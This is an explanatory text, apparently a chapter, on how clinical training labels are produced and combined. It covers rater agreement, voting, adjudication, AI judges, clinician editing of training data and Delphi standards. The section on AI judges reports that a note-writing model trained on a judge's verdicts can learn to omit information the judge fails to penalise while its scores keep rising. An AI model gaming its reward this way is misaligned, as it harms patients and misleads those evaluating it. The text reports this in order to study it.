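The two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, so pₒ is 0.883. By chance, both would have said "fit" for 58/60 × 53/60 = 0.854 of the eyes and "unfit" for 2/60 × 7/60 = 0.004, so pₑ is 0.858. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858), or about 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the table so that the examiners agreed on 27 fit and 26 unfit eyes, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

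Critics think this is unfair to the examiners. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that two experts may both say "fit" most of the time because they correctly recognise that most dogs are healthy, yet the formula treats them as if they were guessing. The complaint is reasonable, but the low figure is still a useful warning here. Of the eight eyes that at least one examiner failed, both failed only one, and a model meant to find bad eyes would have to learn from those eight. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement for each label separately, which here gives 94% for "fit" and 22% for "unfit". They also warn against comparing kappas between studies where the condition is common and studies where it is rare.

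Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of raters. It averages agreement over every pair of raters and compares that average with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each label was used overall.

### Voting and adjudication

The simplest way to combine labels is by majority vote, where several clinicians label each case alone and the most common answer becomes the label. This works well if the clinicians are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If three clinicians are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. But if each of them spots a subtle sign in only 40% of the patients who have it, the majority spots it in even fewer, about 35%. Clinicians with similar training may also miss the same things, and extra votes do not correct these shared mistakes.

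Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how many cases of disease a majority vote can miss. Three retina specialists graded nearly 2,000 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye, then discussed every image they had graded differently until they all agreed. If their final consensus is taken as correct, the individual specialists had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that were moderate or worse. Their majority vote caught 88.1%, and the other 11.9% were identified only through discussion.

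Dust on the lens had been mistaken for disease in some images, and the specialists often disagreed about whether a red dot was a tiny bulge in a blood vessel or a small bleed. They also found that the official grades left some cases unclear. Many disputes disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions. A team could write such definitions into its instructions before labelling more images.

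Clinicians can adjudicate disputed cases by discussing them until they agree, or a senior clinician can decide them alone. Both methods assume that the final decision is closer to the truth than the first opinions were, and that the errors are mostly among the disputed cases. If the first reviewers agree on a wrong answer, the case never goes to adjudication. In a discussion, a confident clinician can also persuade colleagues to accept a wrong answer.

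Adjudication takes a lot of specialists' time, so Krause and colleagues used it sparingly. They trained their model on more than 1.6 million unadjudicated images and used 3,737 adjudicated ones to choose settings such as image resolution. The AUC for moderate or worse disease, measured against adjudicated grades, rose from 0.942 for an earlier model to 0.986. The researchers had also added data, enlarged the images and changed the model's design, so adjudication doesn't account for the whole gain. However, scores measured against adjudicated grades varied less, which made it easier to tell whether a change had helped. A team with few specialist hours would probably do best to have specialists adjudicate the cases it uses for tuning and testing.

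The method used to settle disagreements sometimes makes little difference to the resulting model. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (2020) compared two ways of settling disputes about which cells in a tumour were dividing. A third pathologist's casting vote and a consensus of the original pathologists produced models with nearly identical scores (0.791 and 0.790 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the two methods had changed the total number of cells labelled as dividing by only 0.22%, so similar scores were to be expected.

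### Giving reliable clinicians more weight

A vote counts a careful clinician and a careless one equally. The Dawid–Skene model, which dates from 1979, estimates how reliable each person is and weights their labels accordingly, without needing to know any of the right answers. It proceeds in steps:

1. Take the majority label for each case as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each clinician's labels with the provisional answers to estimate their sensitivity (the share of true cases they find) and specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear).
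3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that each patient has the condition.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

Suppose that clinician A says a patient has sepsis while B and C say not. If t is the share of all patients with sepsis, α is a clinician's sensitivity and β their specificity, step 3 gives

P(sepsis) = t·α_A(1 − α_B)(1 − α_C) / [t·α_A(1 − α_B)(1 − α_C) + (1 − t)(1 − β_A)β_B β_C].

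Say 20% of patients have sepsis. Clinician A finds 90% of cases and wrongly flags 2% of healthy patients, while clinicians B and C each find 60% and wrongly flag 10%. If A flags a patient and B and C don't, and the three err independently, the probability of sepsis is 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.0130), or 69%, even though a majority vote would label the patient healthy.

The calculation multiplies the clinicians' error rates together, which is correct only if their mistakes are independent. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) states this assumption. The calculation also assumes that a clinician is equally reliable on easy and hard patients. The only evidence of a clinician's reliability is agreement with colleagues, which is why *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the method as "a popularity contest for labels". If B and C tend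 to make the same mistakes, A may look like the unreliable one.

The method can do well when those assumptions hold. In a simulation with three to seven votes per item, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found the method six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting. The simulated labellers made independent mistakes, though, and some were deliberately hostile. Without the hostile ones, the advantage fell to 3.0 to 3.5 points.

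Medical teams may have only two labellers. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had two consultant radiologists label 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The researchers then tested whether software could have reproduced the senior radiologist's decisions from the two original labels. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between "yes" and "no" more than one between "yes" and "uncertain". For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the Dawid–Skene labels reached a kappa of only 0.23. Marking the finding as present whenever either radiologist had seen it reached about 0.90, presumably because the senior radiologist usually sided with the one who had seen it. That rule would do badly on a task where false alarms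 are the usual mistake.

Weighting can still work with only two labellers, since a related method, MACE, also reached about 0.90. But without the senior radiologist's decisions, the team could not have known which method to trust.

### Keeping every label

A team can also keep every clinician's label rather than choose one. It then trains the model on the proportions, so a case that two of three clinicians called sepsis counts as two-thirds sepsis. Krause and colleagues did something similar when they trained their model to predict grades from two sources separately.

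This approach assumes that disagreement between clinicians reflects real doubt about the patient or a reasonable difference of opinion. If one clinician clicked the wrong button, the model learns from a mistake. The hospital will still need a cutoff at which the model alerts someone, so the approach only postpones part of the decision.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) offers a sensible way to decide whether to adjudicate a disagreement or preserve it. Its example is a note that an AI system writes after a consultation. The note either includes the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns or it doesn't, so if two reviewers disagree, one has made an error and an adjudicator should correct it. But good clinicians can differ on whether the note is complete enough, and that disagreement is information worth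 keeping. Engineers can't sort labels into these two kinds without clinicians, but they can make sure the original labels are kept, because nobody can recover them once they have been merged into a single column.

### Eleven consultants and 60 cases

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, studied how disagreement among experienced clinicians affects models. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital rated the same 60 cases from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). Each case was an hourly snapshot of six variables: heart rate, blood pressure, two measures of oxygen and the doses of two drugs that support the circulation. The consultants' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.383, which is usually called "fair".

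The researchers trained a separate model on each Glasgow consultant's ratings and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half the records came from patients who left intensive care alive within the hour, and half from patients who died within the hour. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and the lowest was −0.01. The models agreed less about patients who were about to be discharged (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than about those who were about to die (0.267). Whether a model rated a Bern patient as ready to leave could therefore depend on which consultant had supplied its training labels.

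Majority voting among all 11 consultants did not solve the problem. A model trained on their majority rating scored 0.254 on the Bern records, using a form of the F1 score that is in effect the share of records classified correctly. The researchers then tried keeping only the consultants whose ratings were "learnable". To measure this, they trained a model on four-fifths of a consultant's ratings, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. The scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. A model trained on the majority rating of only the consultants who scored above 0.7 reached 0.438 on the Bern records, better than almost all the individual consultants' models.

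This result is appealing because a team can check learnability without knowing any right answers. But 60 cases are very few for a five-point scale. One consultant gave the label E to only one patient (1.7%). The difference between learnability scores of 0.68 and 0.72 is two or three cases, so a slightly different sample could have changed which consultants were included.

The test was also odd because the consultants had rated how ill patients were, not whether they would be discharged or die within the hour. The scoring counted only an A as correct for a discharge and only an E for a death. A vote among people who use the ends of a scale differently may rarely produce an A or an E, which could explain part of the poor result for voting. When the researchers used five hours of data per patient and a more forgiving scoring rule, the selective vote was only slightly better than the full one.

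Learnable ratings are not necessarily correct. A model can easily predict a consultant who always follows one simple rule, but with only 60 examples it may poorly predict one who weighs the six variables in a subtler way. Of two of the most learnable consultants, one gave a C to 3.3% of cases and the other to 36.7%, and the models trained on their ratings agreed at a kappa of only 0.27. Sylolypavan and colleagues accept that most of their models performed poorly and call for a larger study, with repeated cases to show whether each consultant rates the same case consistently.

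They also doubt that a team can rely on a "super expert" whose opinion settles everything, but their evidence is weak. The data were anonymous, so they did not know which consultants were senior. They relied instead on a modest correlation (0.51) between how well each consultant's model performed in Glasgow and in Bern.

The same idea can apply to cases instead of people. In *Automated detection of poor-quality data* (2021), Dakka, Nguyen and colleagues, most of them at the company Presagen, removed training examples that several models repeatedly failed to learn. For children's chest X-rays, they asked a radiologist to re-read 100 flagged images and 100 unflagged ones without seeing the original labels. The radiologist agreed with those labels at a kappa of about 0.65 on the unflagged images and 0.05 on the flagged ones, so the flagged images seem to have been hard for people too. Leaving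 such cases out of training may help a model, but leaving them out of the test is riskier because hospitals will still see children with unclear X-rays.

### How much missing information explains

Clinicians may disagree because they lack information, make mistakes or face a question that medicine hasn't settled. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. They used HealthBench, a collection of health questions and chatbot answers that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians had judged whether each answer met a written criterion, such as referring the user to emergency care. The analysis covers 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

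Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in the labels and the criterion explained 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained by either. Discarding the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so excluding labellers, as the Glasgow study did, would have made almost no difference here. Perhaps a yes-or-no question about a written criterion leaves less room for personal habits than a five-point scale does.

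A separate group of physicians had marked some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained, so Borgohain and Mariathas could compare them.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | (baseline) |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing context or ambiguous wording raised the odds of a dispute (disputed cases divided by undisputed ones) to 2.55 times the odds when there was no uncertainty. True medical uncertainty made no measurable difference.

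The second result concerns physicians' judgments of a chatbot's answer, not their diagnoses of the patient. When medicine has no settled answer, physicians can all agree that a good reply should admit it, and criteria about expressing uncertainty had the lowest disagreement rate, at 19.2%. The same physicians might have disagreed a good deal about what was wrong with the patient.

Missing information also appears to explain some of the disagreement over the chest X-rays. The two Cambridge radiologists labelled the images without the patients' histories, and their kappas ranged from 0.15 for atelectasis to 0.67 for fluid around the lungs. The senior radiologist who settled their disputes told Fytas and colleagues that many arose because they had to interpret signs without the history. A dense patch could be infection, fluid or blood, and a radiologist would normally use the history to decide.

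When the same two radiologists labelled the written reports, which the original radiologists had usually produced with that context, their kappas rose to between 0.80 and 0.94. But their agreement did not mean that the reports matched the images. The reports did not record as positive 75% of the atelectasis cases in the adjudicated image labels. The choice of labels also affected which model looked best. For one family of models, the atelectasis rankings under image labels and report labels were almost unrelated.

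Engineers can reduce some of this disagreement by rewriting ambiguous questions, defining borderline terms and giving labellers the notes a doctor would normally have. But if labellers see the notes and the model sees only the image, the model has to reproduce answers that partly depend on information it lacks. The team may need to give the model the notes too, which means linking more of the patient's records and getting permission to do so.

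Engineers and clinicians cannot expect to fix most of the disagreement. In HealthBench, the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict the disagreements from the text, but their best attempt had an AUC of 0.58, barely better than chance. Some of the unexplained disagreement is probably ordinary inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reviewed the same borderline breast biopsies a second time repeated their first diagnosis just 53% of the time. No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, and 94.1% of the cases had only two judges, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement comes from inconsistency. More judges per case would average out the inconsistency but would cost more.

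### Errors that first reviewers missed

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) shows that reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Its dataset, MDHJudgments, contains 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, including 140 from a chatbot that the researchers had told to insert an error. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers checked the answers section by section. In 1,741 sections with at least two reviewers, everyone agreed that there was a factual claim to check. The reviewers disagreed about whether there was an error in 402 of these sections, and they all found one in only six.

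Cecil and Freedman then used GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, as an AI judge to look for errors, and it flagged another 389 sections. Doctors and professional fact-checkers separately adjudicated a pool of 834 sections, made up of the flagged sections and a few others. The doctors found errors in 692 and the fact-checkers in 596. The table shows how well an individual first reviewer and the AI judge matched labels that included the adjudicators' decisions.

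| Labeller | Share of errors found (doctors / fact-checkers adjudicating) | Share of flags that were correct (doctors / fact-checkers adjudicating) |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 21% / 20% | 87% / 75% |
| AI judge | 71% / 80% | 90% / 90% |

The medical professionals among the first reviewers found the fewest errors, about 12%, compared with 22% for students and 37% for AI researchers. The comparison is rough because the groups checked different sections. But students and AI researchers had to look up at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on memory. Requiring a doctor to check a source may therefore improve the labels more than hiring a second doctor who doesn't check one.

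The result also shows how much a reference standard can distort a test. When Cecil and Freedman counted only the sections on which all the first reviewers had agreed, just 2% of the AI judge's flags were correct, and an engineer relying on those labels would have rejected the judge.

The size of the gap is less certain. Cecil and Freedman told the first reviewers they need not check references, while the adjudicators could count a false citation as an error. The adjudicators also read comments from the earlier reviewers and the AI judge before making their final decision. They found errors in 65% of cases on first reading and in another 20% after seeing the comments, some of which may have misled them. The AI judge had also helped to choose which sections the adjudicators saw, which favours it. Fresh runs of GPT-5 found 67% to 74% of the errors and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found 59% to 65%,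 still about three times the share a first reviewer found.

Adjudication did not settle the answer either. Two doctors reviewing the same section disagreed 19% of the time, and two fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time. Although the doctors agreed 81% of the time, their score on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was only 0.05, because nearly every section in the pool contained an error, which made agreement by chance likely. The doctors agreed only twice that a section had no errors.

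Cecil and Freedman repeated the exercise on MedExpert, an existing dataset in which experts had marked errors in chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. They sent doctors the sections where the AI judge had marked an error and the original experts had not. The doctors agreed with the judge on 78% of them. Some of these errors were trivial or outside what the original experts were looking for, but one was a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis.

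### AI judges as labellers

An AI judge can write labels on its own, cheaply and without fatigue, but in MDHJudgments it missed some errors that people had found. Cecil and Freedman conclude that it should add to human review, not replace it.

Abou Mrad and colleagues explain that a model trained on a judge's verdicts learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, so an error the judge misses can become more common while the scores keep improving. They cite a test of eight AI judge designs, which were good at detecting facts that had been added to a clinical note or altered, but little better than chance at detecting removed ones. A note-writing model trained on such verdicts could omit the chest-pain instruction without lowering its score.

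A judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss every unsafe one. In a constructed example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, clinicians consider five of 100 notes unsafe. The judge passes all five and wrongly flags five safe ones, yet it agrees with the clinicians on 90% of the notes. Kappa, at about −0.05, would reveal the problem, and so would a count of missed cases.

Several groups have already trained clinical models on AI judges' scores, and two of them report that clinicians rated their models well without knowing which model they were rating. But Abou Mrad and colleagues found no study that trained otherwise identical models, one on AI judges' labels and the other on clinicians' labels, and compared them prospectively on independent clinical measures. In a review they cite, 13 of 49 healthcare studies used AI judges without any validation by human experts.

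They recommend that clinicians keep reviewing a random sample of cases, including those on which the judge and the clinicians agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. The reviewers should not see the judge's verdict before reaching their own. In one mammography experiment, incorrect suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

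## Letting clinicians correct the training data

Clinicians usually label records before a model exists. In data-centric steering, they also change the training data once they can see how the model behaves. The algorithm stays the same, so any change in the model's performance comes from their changes to the data.

The process is a loop:

1. The system shows the clinician what is in the training data, what may be wrong with it and what the model's predictions depend on.
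2. The clinician leaves out a variable, filters out some patients or corrects values.
3. The system retrains the model and shows how its accuracy has changed.
4. The clinician keeps the change, reverses it or tries another.

For example, a nurse who sees some patients' blood pressure recorded as zero knows that the readings are missing. She sets a lower limit to exclude them, retrains the model and checks whether its predictions improve.

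### Three dashboards and two ways to edit

Most of the evidence discussed here comes from one research group, led from KU Leuven in Belgium. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) describes a steering system built around a public diabetes dataset. The dataset covers 768 women of the Pima, a Native American people, and has eight variables, including blood glucose, age and body mass index (BMI). The researchers chose it partly for its faults, such as its many zeros.

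One study tested which explanations help people improve a model. It randomly assigned healthcare workers to one of three dashboards, which explained the training data, the model (for instance, its most important variables) or both. Participants had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy. Of those who saw both kinds of explanation, 88.8% beat the starting accuracy. The reported figures for the other groups are 59.25% with the data dashboard and 40% with the model dashboard, but these two may have been swapped, because each percentage is possible only with the other group's number of participants.

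The combined dashboard was also the most demanding. The researchers excluded 22 of their 92 recruits for not finishing the questions or tasks, and only 18 of the remaining 70 had used that version. If more people gave up on it than on the others, those who finished may have been unusually capable.

In the next experiment, Bhattacharya and colleagues kept the combined dashboard and compared two ways of editing, manual and automated steering. This is the 2025 study in which they suggested, without testing it, that shared decision-making improves training data. They recruited 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned 37 to each method.

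The manual group could drop variables and set upper and lower limits on the rest. The automated group saw a list of possible problems, such as outliers or too few diabetic patients, and chose which ones an algorithm should fix. Everyone had ten minutes to make the model as accurate as possible and could retrain it repeatedly.

| Result | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who beat the starting accuracy | 84% | 67% |
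| Effectiveness (share of attempted changes that raised accuracy) | 0.71 | 0.51 |

The manual group had significantly higher final accuracy and effectiveness than the other group. It also clicked more, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they retrained the model.

Trust did not differ significantly between the groups either. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that manual control maintains trust, but an experiment with 74 people could easily miss a modest effect. Some of the manual group worried about having so much control over medical data, and some became sceptical when their changes made the model worse. The manual group's scores on questions about how the system worked rose significantly, while the automated group's did not, but the two groups' gains did not differ significantly.

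The experiment is reasonable evidence that healthcare workers get higher scores with direct controls than with a menu of automatic fixes. It does not show how much their clinical knowledge helped, because nobody without that knowledge used the same controls. A person who knew nothing about diabetes could also have adjusted the limits until accuracy rose.

### Steering by the test score

Engineers normally keep some patients' data out of training and use it to test the finished model. A model can fit its training data too closely, so the test shows whether it also works for other patients. In EXMOS, the first model was right for 84% of the training patients and 80% of the test patients.

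The dashboard showed the model's score on the test patients. The researchers asked participants to maximise this score, let them retrain the model repeatedly and told them to finish with the highest-scoring version. The test scores therefore influenced which training data participants chose, and participants could have fitted the model to the test patients without realising it.

The 74-person experiment probably has the same problem. Its paper does not specify which patients the accuracy figure describes, but Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2024) present one system and one dataset for all three of their studies, with 70, 30 and 74 participants, in *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI*.

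With so few patients, accuracy can rise by luck. If the researchers kept back a fifth of the 768 women for testing, a common choice, the test had about 154 patients, and one more correct prediction would raise accuracy by 0.65 percentage points. If a participant makes three unrelated changes, each with an even chance of raising the score by luck, the chance that at least one raises it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Real attempts build on one another, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but it shows why the starting accuracy is easy to beat.

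Both groups retrained the model about equally often, so luck is less likely to explain the gap between them. However, the manual controls allow far more versions of the dataset than a short list of fixes does, so they give more chances to find a version that happens to suit the test patients.

The usual remedy is to set aside another group of patients and keep the model's results on them hidden until the editing is over. The HACHI project, in which clinicians steered an AI agent, illustrates why this is useful. Feng and colleagues showed the team the model's performance on held-out patients between rounds. In the kidney-injury task, the third round improved the AUC for patients from the main period but not for later patients.

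Aiming for accuracy can also encourage bad edits. The EXMOS paper gives the example of a user excluding patients over 80. If that limit also removes them from the test data, accuracy may rise just because the difficult cases are gone, and nobody will know how the model performs on people over 80. Bhattacharya and colleagues recognise the tension and leave open whether accuracy or data quality should come first. I think a hospital has to put data quality first, at least until someone has checked the model's accuracy on new patients.

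### Filling gaps with synthetic patients

Removing records cannot help patients who are too rare in the data. Ideally, the team would collect more records from such patients. When it can't, software can generate synthetic records modelled on real patients.

*Explanatory Debiasing* (Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures to find gaps in the data. A group's representation rate is its number of records divided by the number in the largest group for the same variable. Coverage is the minimum number of records that each group needs, such as 200 per group in the paper's example of 900 patients grouped by disease severity. The coverage rate scores how well the dataset meets that minimum.

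| Severity | Records | Representation rate | Meets the minimum of 200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 500/500 = 1.0 | Yes |
| Moderate | 150 | 150/500 = 0.3 | No |
| Severe | 250 | 250/500 = 0.5 | Yes |

Fifty more moderate cases would meet the minimum. Raising that group's representation rate to 1.0 would take 350 more, and if all of them were synthetic, they would make up 70% of the moderate cases.

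The researchers asked 35 healthcare workers, again recruited through Prolific, to improve a different diabetes dataset, with 4,303 patients and 17 variables. The starting model was 93% accurate. Participants had up to 30 minutes to find under-represented groups, request synthetic patients with chosen characteristics, correct or delete implausible ones, and retrain the model. The generator paired a neural network that creates records with another that distinguishes them from real ones. Such software can still produce contradictory records, like a patient with a high obesity level and a BMI below 18.

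Of the 35 participants, 31 raised both rates, by an average of about 4% for representation and 6% for coverage. Adding records to a rare group raises its representation rate even if the records are unrealistic, so the accuracy results are more informative than these gains. Twenty-four participants raised the model's accuracy, by an average of 2.1%, and the other 11 left it unchanged.

For comparison, the researchers had software search for the generator settings that gave the highest rates, without anyone checking the records. The resulting model was 93.8% accurate. They report that participants did 1.3% better than the software on average, but this is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If 24 people gained 2.1% and 11 gained nothing, the average gain was about 1.4%, compared with 0.86% for the software, a difference of only about 0.6%.

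People who improved the model made about as many edits as those who didn't, but they made over 28% more changes to diagnostic measures such as blood glucose and cholesterol. The generator probably made more mistakes in these measures, and correcting them takes clinical knowledge. This is the best evidence in these experiments that such knowledge helps, though the researchers found the pattern afterwards and did not assign anyone to edit particular variables. Physicians also raised the representation rate more than the other groups, but accuracy did not differ significantly by profession or experience.

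The dataset's overall quality score fell, mainly because its variables became more strongly correlated, which the score penalizes. Participants reasonably explained that many people with diabetes have both a high BMI and high blood pressure. One had corrected synthetic patients with a very low BMI and very high blood pressure. But some real patients are thin and have high blood pressure, so a clinician who edits every record to match the typical case could remove the unusual patients the exercise was meant to add. Only data from more real patients could show whether the corrections made the dataset more realistic or removed realistic but unusual cases.

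The accuracy gains were also measured across the whole dataset, so they don't establish that predictions improved for the rare groups. The paper's guidelines include a final test on untouched data, but participants could see how each retraining changed the accuracy, so the patients used to measure it had already influenced their edits. Trust in the system rose by about 7%, but the study had no comparison group, and people may trust a system more after half an hour of practice with it.

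The participants in these studies differed from a typical hospital team. In the 74-person experiment, 60 were in their twenties. The researchers in the 35-person study screened participants with a questionnaire but did not check their professional credentials themselves. No policymaker took part in any of the three experiments, and no participant had to use the resulting model on a patient.

### Corrections to hospital records, notes and images

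Clinicians have since helped with larger and messier datasets. In *Can Physician Expertise Improve Machine Learning Identification of Delirium?*, Qin, Ye and colleagues (2026) used data from 3,862 admissions to six Toronto hospitals. About a quarter of the admissions involved delirium, a state of sudden confusion. Physicians helped decide which variables to keep. They also noticed that a model that never predicted delirium would be right about 75% of the time, so they asked the developers to focus on finding cases instead of on accuracy.

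The main result is an F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of flags that are correct. On patients from a later period, the physicians' version scored 0.719 and a version with automatically selected variables scored 0.652. The size of the gain is doubtful because another table lists 0.646 for the same type of model in the same period. Across several periods, the automatic version had a higher average (0.749 against 0.701), but its results varied much more.

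A more basic problem with the physicians' version was that its ten strongest risk factors included F05, the diagnosis code for delirium itself. A hospital could use such a model to count past cases but not to warn staff. Clinical review caught this kind of error in the HACHI project but apparently not here.

When clinicians correct text, an accurate correction can still be bad training data. Many doctors now use AI software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor then edits. The edited notes are a readily available source of training data, but some of the edits rely on information the model didn't have. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), which has several authors at Abridge, a company that makes such software, examined 30,000 consultations from a product in use. It estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change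 that the model's input didn't support. For example, a doctor might add a recent test result. A model trained to produce that note learns to write down results that aren't in its input.

They split each edited note into separate changes. They reverse those that the information available to the model can't support and those that reflect one doctor's taste, such as a preference for bullet points, then train the model on the remaining edits. Training on all the edits brought drafts closer to the notes clinicians had written but added unsupported statements. Training on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported statements.

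The training experiment used simulated edits because no public collection of real ones exists. The researchers had a language model revise AI-written hospital summaries from 5,821 admissions to match the ones clinicians had written for the same patients. Nurse practitioners judged all 25 edits in a sample reasonable. Real doctors in a hurry may edit less predictably. Still, the underlying problem comes from the real notes and applies to any team that treats a clinician's correction as a label.

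Tools for correcting image models have a longer history. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) reviews those that outline structures in images, starting with Crayons, a 2003 system whose users retrained the model by painting corrections onto a picture. In Cellpose 2.0, a person corrects and completes the outlines of cells, and the system retrains on all the corrections so far before the next image. MONAI Label, a tool for medical images, can also select which image the user should label next. Some other tools adapt the model only to the image on the screen, so a correction may not help with later patients.

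An outline drawn on a medical image is easier to correct than a table of patient data, because the reviewer can compare the outline with the image. When someone drops a variable from a diabetes dataset, the model's score is often the only way to check that decision.

Experts can also correct AI-written labels before a model first trains on them. In *Clinical Cognition Alignment for Gastrointestinal Diagnosis with Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote step-by-step explanations of endoscopy images. Human experts then reviewed the explanations and rewrote those with factual errors.

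Another option is to constrain the model instead of changing the data. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) starts from the fact that many models can fit the same data equally well but make different predictions for individual patients. The researchers surveyed clinicians about prostate cancer and built their answers into a model as constraints, without reducing its performance. This approach doesn't help when the records themselves are wrong, but it suits cases where clinicians know how a risk factor should affect predictions and can't point to a faulty record.

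### Who approves an edit, and who can undo it

The Leuven researchers propose several safeguards, most of which nobody has tested.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Approval by other clinicians | Proposed after four of 30 EXMOS interviewees raised it; untested |
| Editing sessions with engineers | Proposed; used in HACHI, but without a comparison group |
| Return to the original data and model | Built into EXMOS; its effect was not measured separately |
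| History of every version, with rollback to any of them | Proposed after three of 30 interviewees raised it; untested |
| Warnings about risky edits | Built into the synthetic-data system; not compared with a version without them |

Under peer approval, one clinician would propose a change, and a panel of senior doctors, nurses or medical researchers would accept or refuse it. The panel would therefore hold what a shared decision-making framework calls the decision right. Bhattacharya and colleagues expect this review to prevent the loss of important data. The review could also reveal disagreements between professions. One EXMOS interviewee said that some specialists might consider insulin an important variable for diabetes, while nurses did not.

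A panel of clinicians could still approve edits that improve accuracy only for the test patients, so its sessions with engineers matter. The engineers could set aside data from some patients and limit how often anyone sees the results for them. The panel could also judge the medical reason for an edit before it sees the new accuracy score. Correcting zeros that stand for missing readings is justified whether accuracy rises or falls, but higher accuracy alone could be used to justify excluding almost any patient.

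Warnings alone may not stop people from generating too many records. The synthetic-data system warned people who requested far more records than a small group could support, but it set no upper limit, and some participants generated more than 50,000 records from the original 4,303. The researchers now recommend a strict limit.

Rolling back to an earlier version of the data helps only if someone notices the mistake. The hospital also has to store each version with the model trained on it. Those versions will include records that someone later removed on purpose. A clinician may want to restore them, but the hospital needs a rule against restoring records that were removed because a patient objected to their use.

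## Agreed standards for describing health datasets and their gaps

A version history helps the people who built a dataset, but an engineer at another hospital who gets the data five years later has only the description that came with it. She cannot know that one ward changed its monitors in year three, or that the team left out patients receiving end-of-life care, unless someone wrote it down. Several groups have tried to agree on what every description should contain. Most have used some form of the Delphi process, in which a panel votes repeatedly and anonymously on a list of statements.

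### How a Delphi panel decides

The details vary, but the process usually goes like this:

1. The organisers draft a list of items from earlier research and experts' suggestions.
2. Panel members rate each item separately and anonymously.
3. The organisers send back the results. Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues (2024), in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, gave their panel the average ratings, the spread, a summary of the comments and each member's own previous answer.
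4. The organisers reword items in response to the comments, and the panel rates them again.
5. A threshold, set in advance, determines which items stay.
6. A smaller group may then meet to settle the final list.

Anonymity lets a junior nurse disagree with a professor without risk, and lets the professor change position without embarrassment.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes STANDING Together, the largest project of this kind for health datasets. In its online rounds, voters rated each item on a five-point scale from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include", and the organisers would drop an item only if at least 75% voted to exclude it. At the final meeting, an item needed 70% of the votes to stay. If 10% or more of the participants abstained, the vote was void and they discussed the item again.

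Suppose someone proposes that every dataset description name the make of each bedside monitor. Many voters object that the make matters only if it affects the readings, so the organisers narrow the item to new devices that could affect the readings. The item and votes in this table are imaginary, but the rules and the number of voters come from STANDING Together.

| Stage | Voters | Exclude | Unsure or abstain | Include | Result |
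|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, original wording | 194 | 90 (46%) | 30 (15%) | 74 (38%) | Stays, since under 75% voted to exclude it |
| Online, new wording | 106 | 22 (21%) | 14 (13%) | 70 (66%) | Stays |
| Meeting, first vote | 26 | 5 (19%) | 3 (12%) | 18 (69%) | Void, too many abstentions |
| Meeting, second vote | 26 | 7 (27%) | 0 | 19 (73%) | Accepted |

If one more person at the meeting had voted against the item, its support would have fallen to 69% and it would have failed. The online voters had much less power. It would have taken 146 of the 194 to remove an item in the first round, and no real item was dropped in any online round. Their comments did change the wording, and the people at the meeting saw their votes, but the 26 people at the meeting made the decisions.

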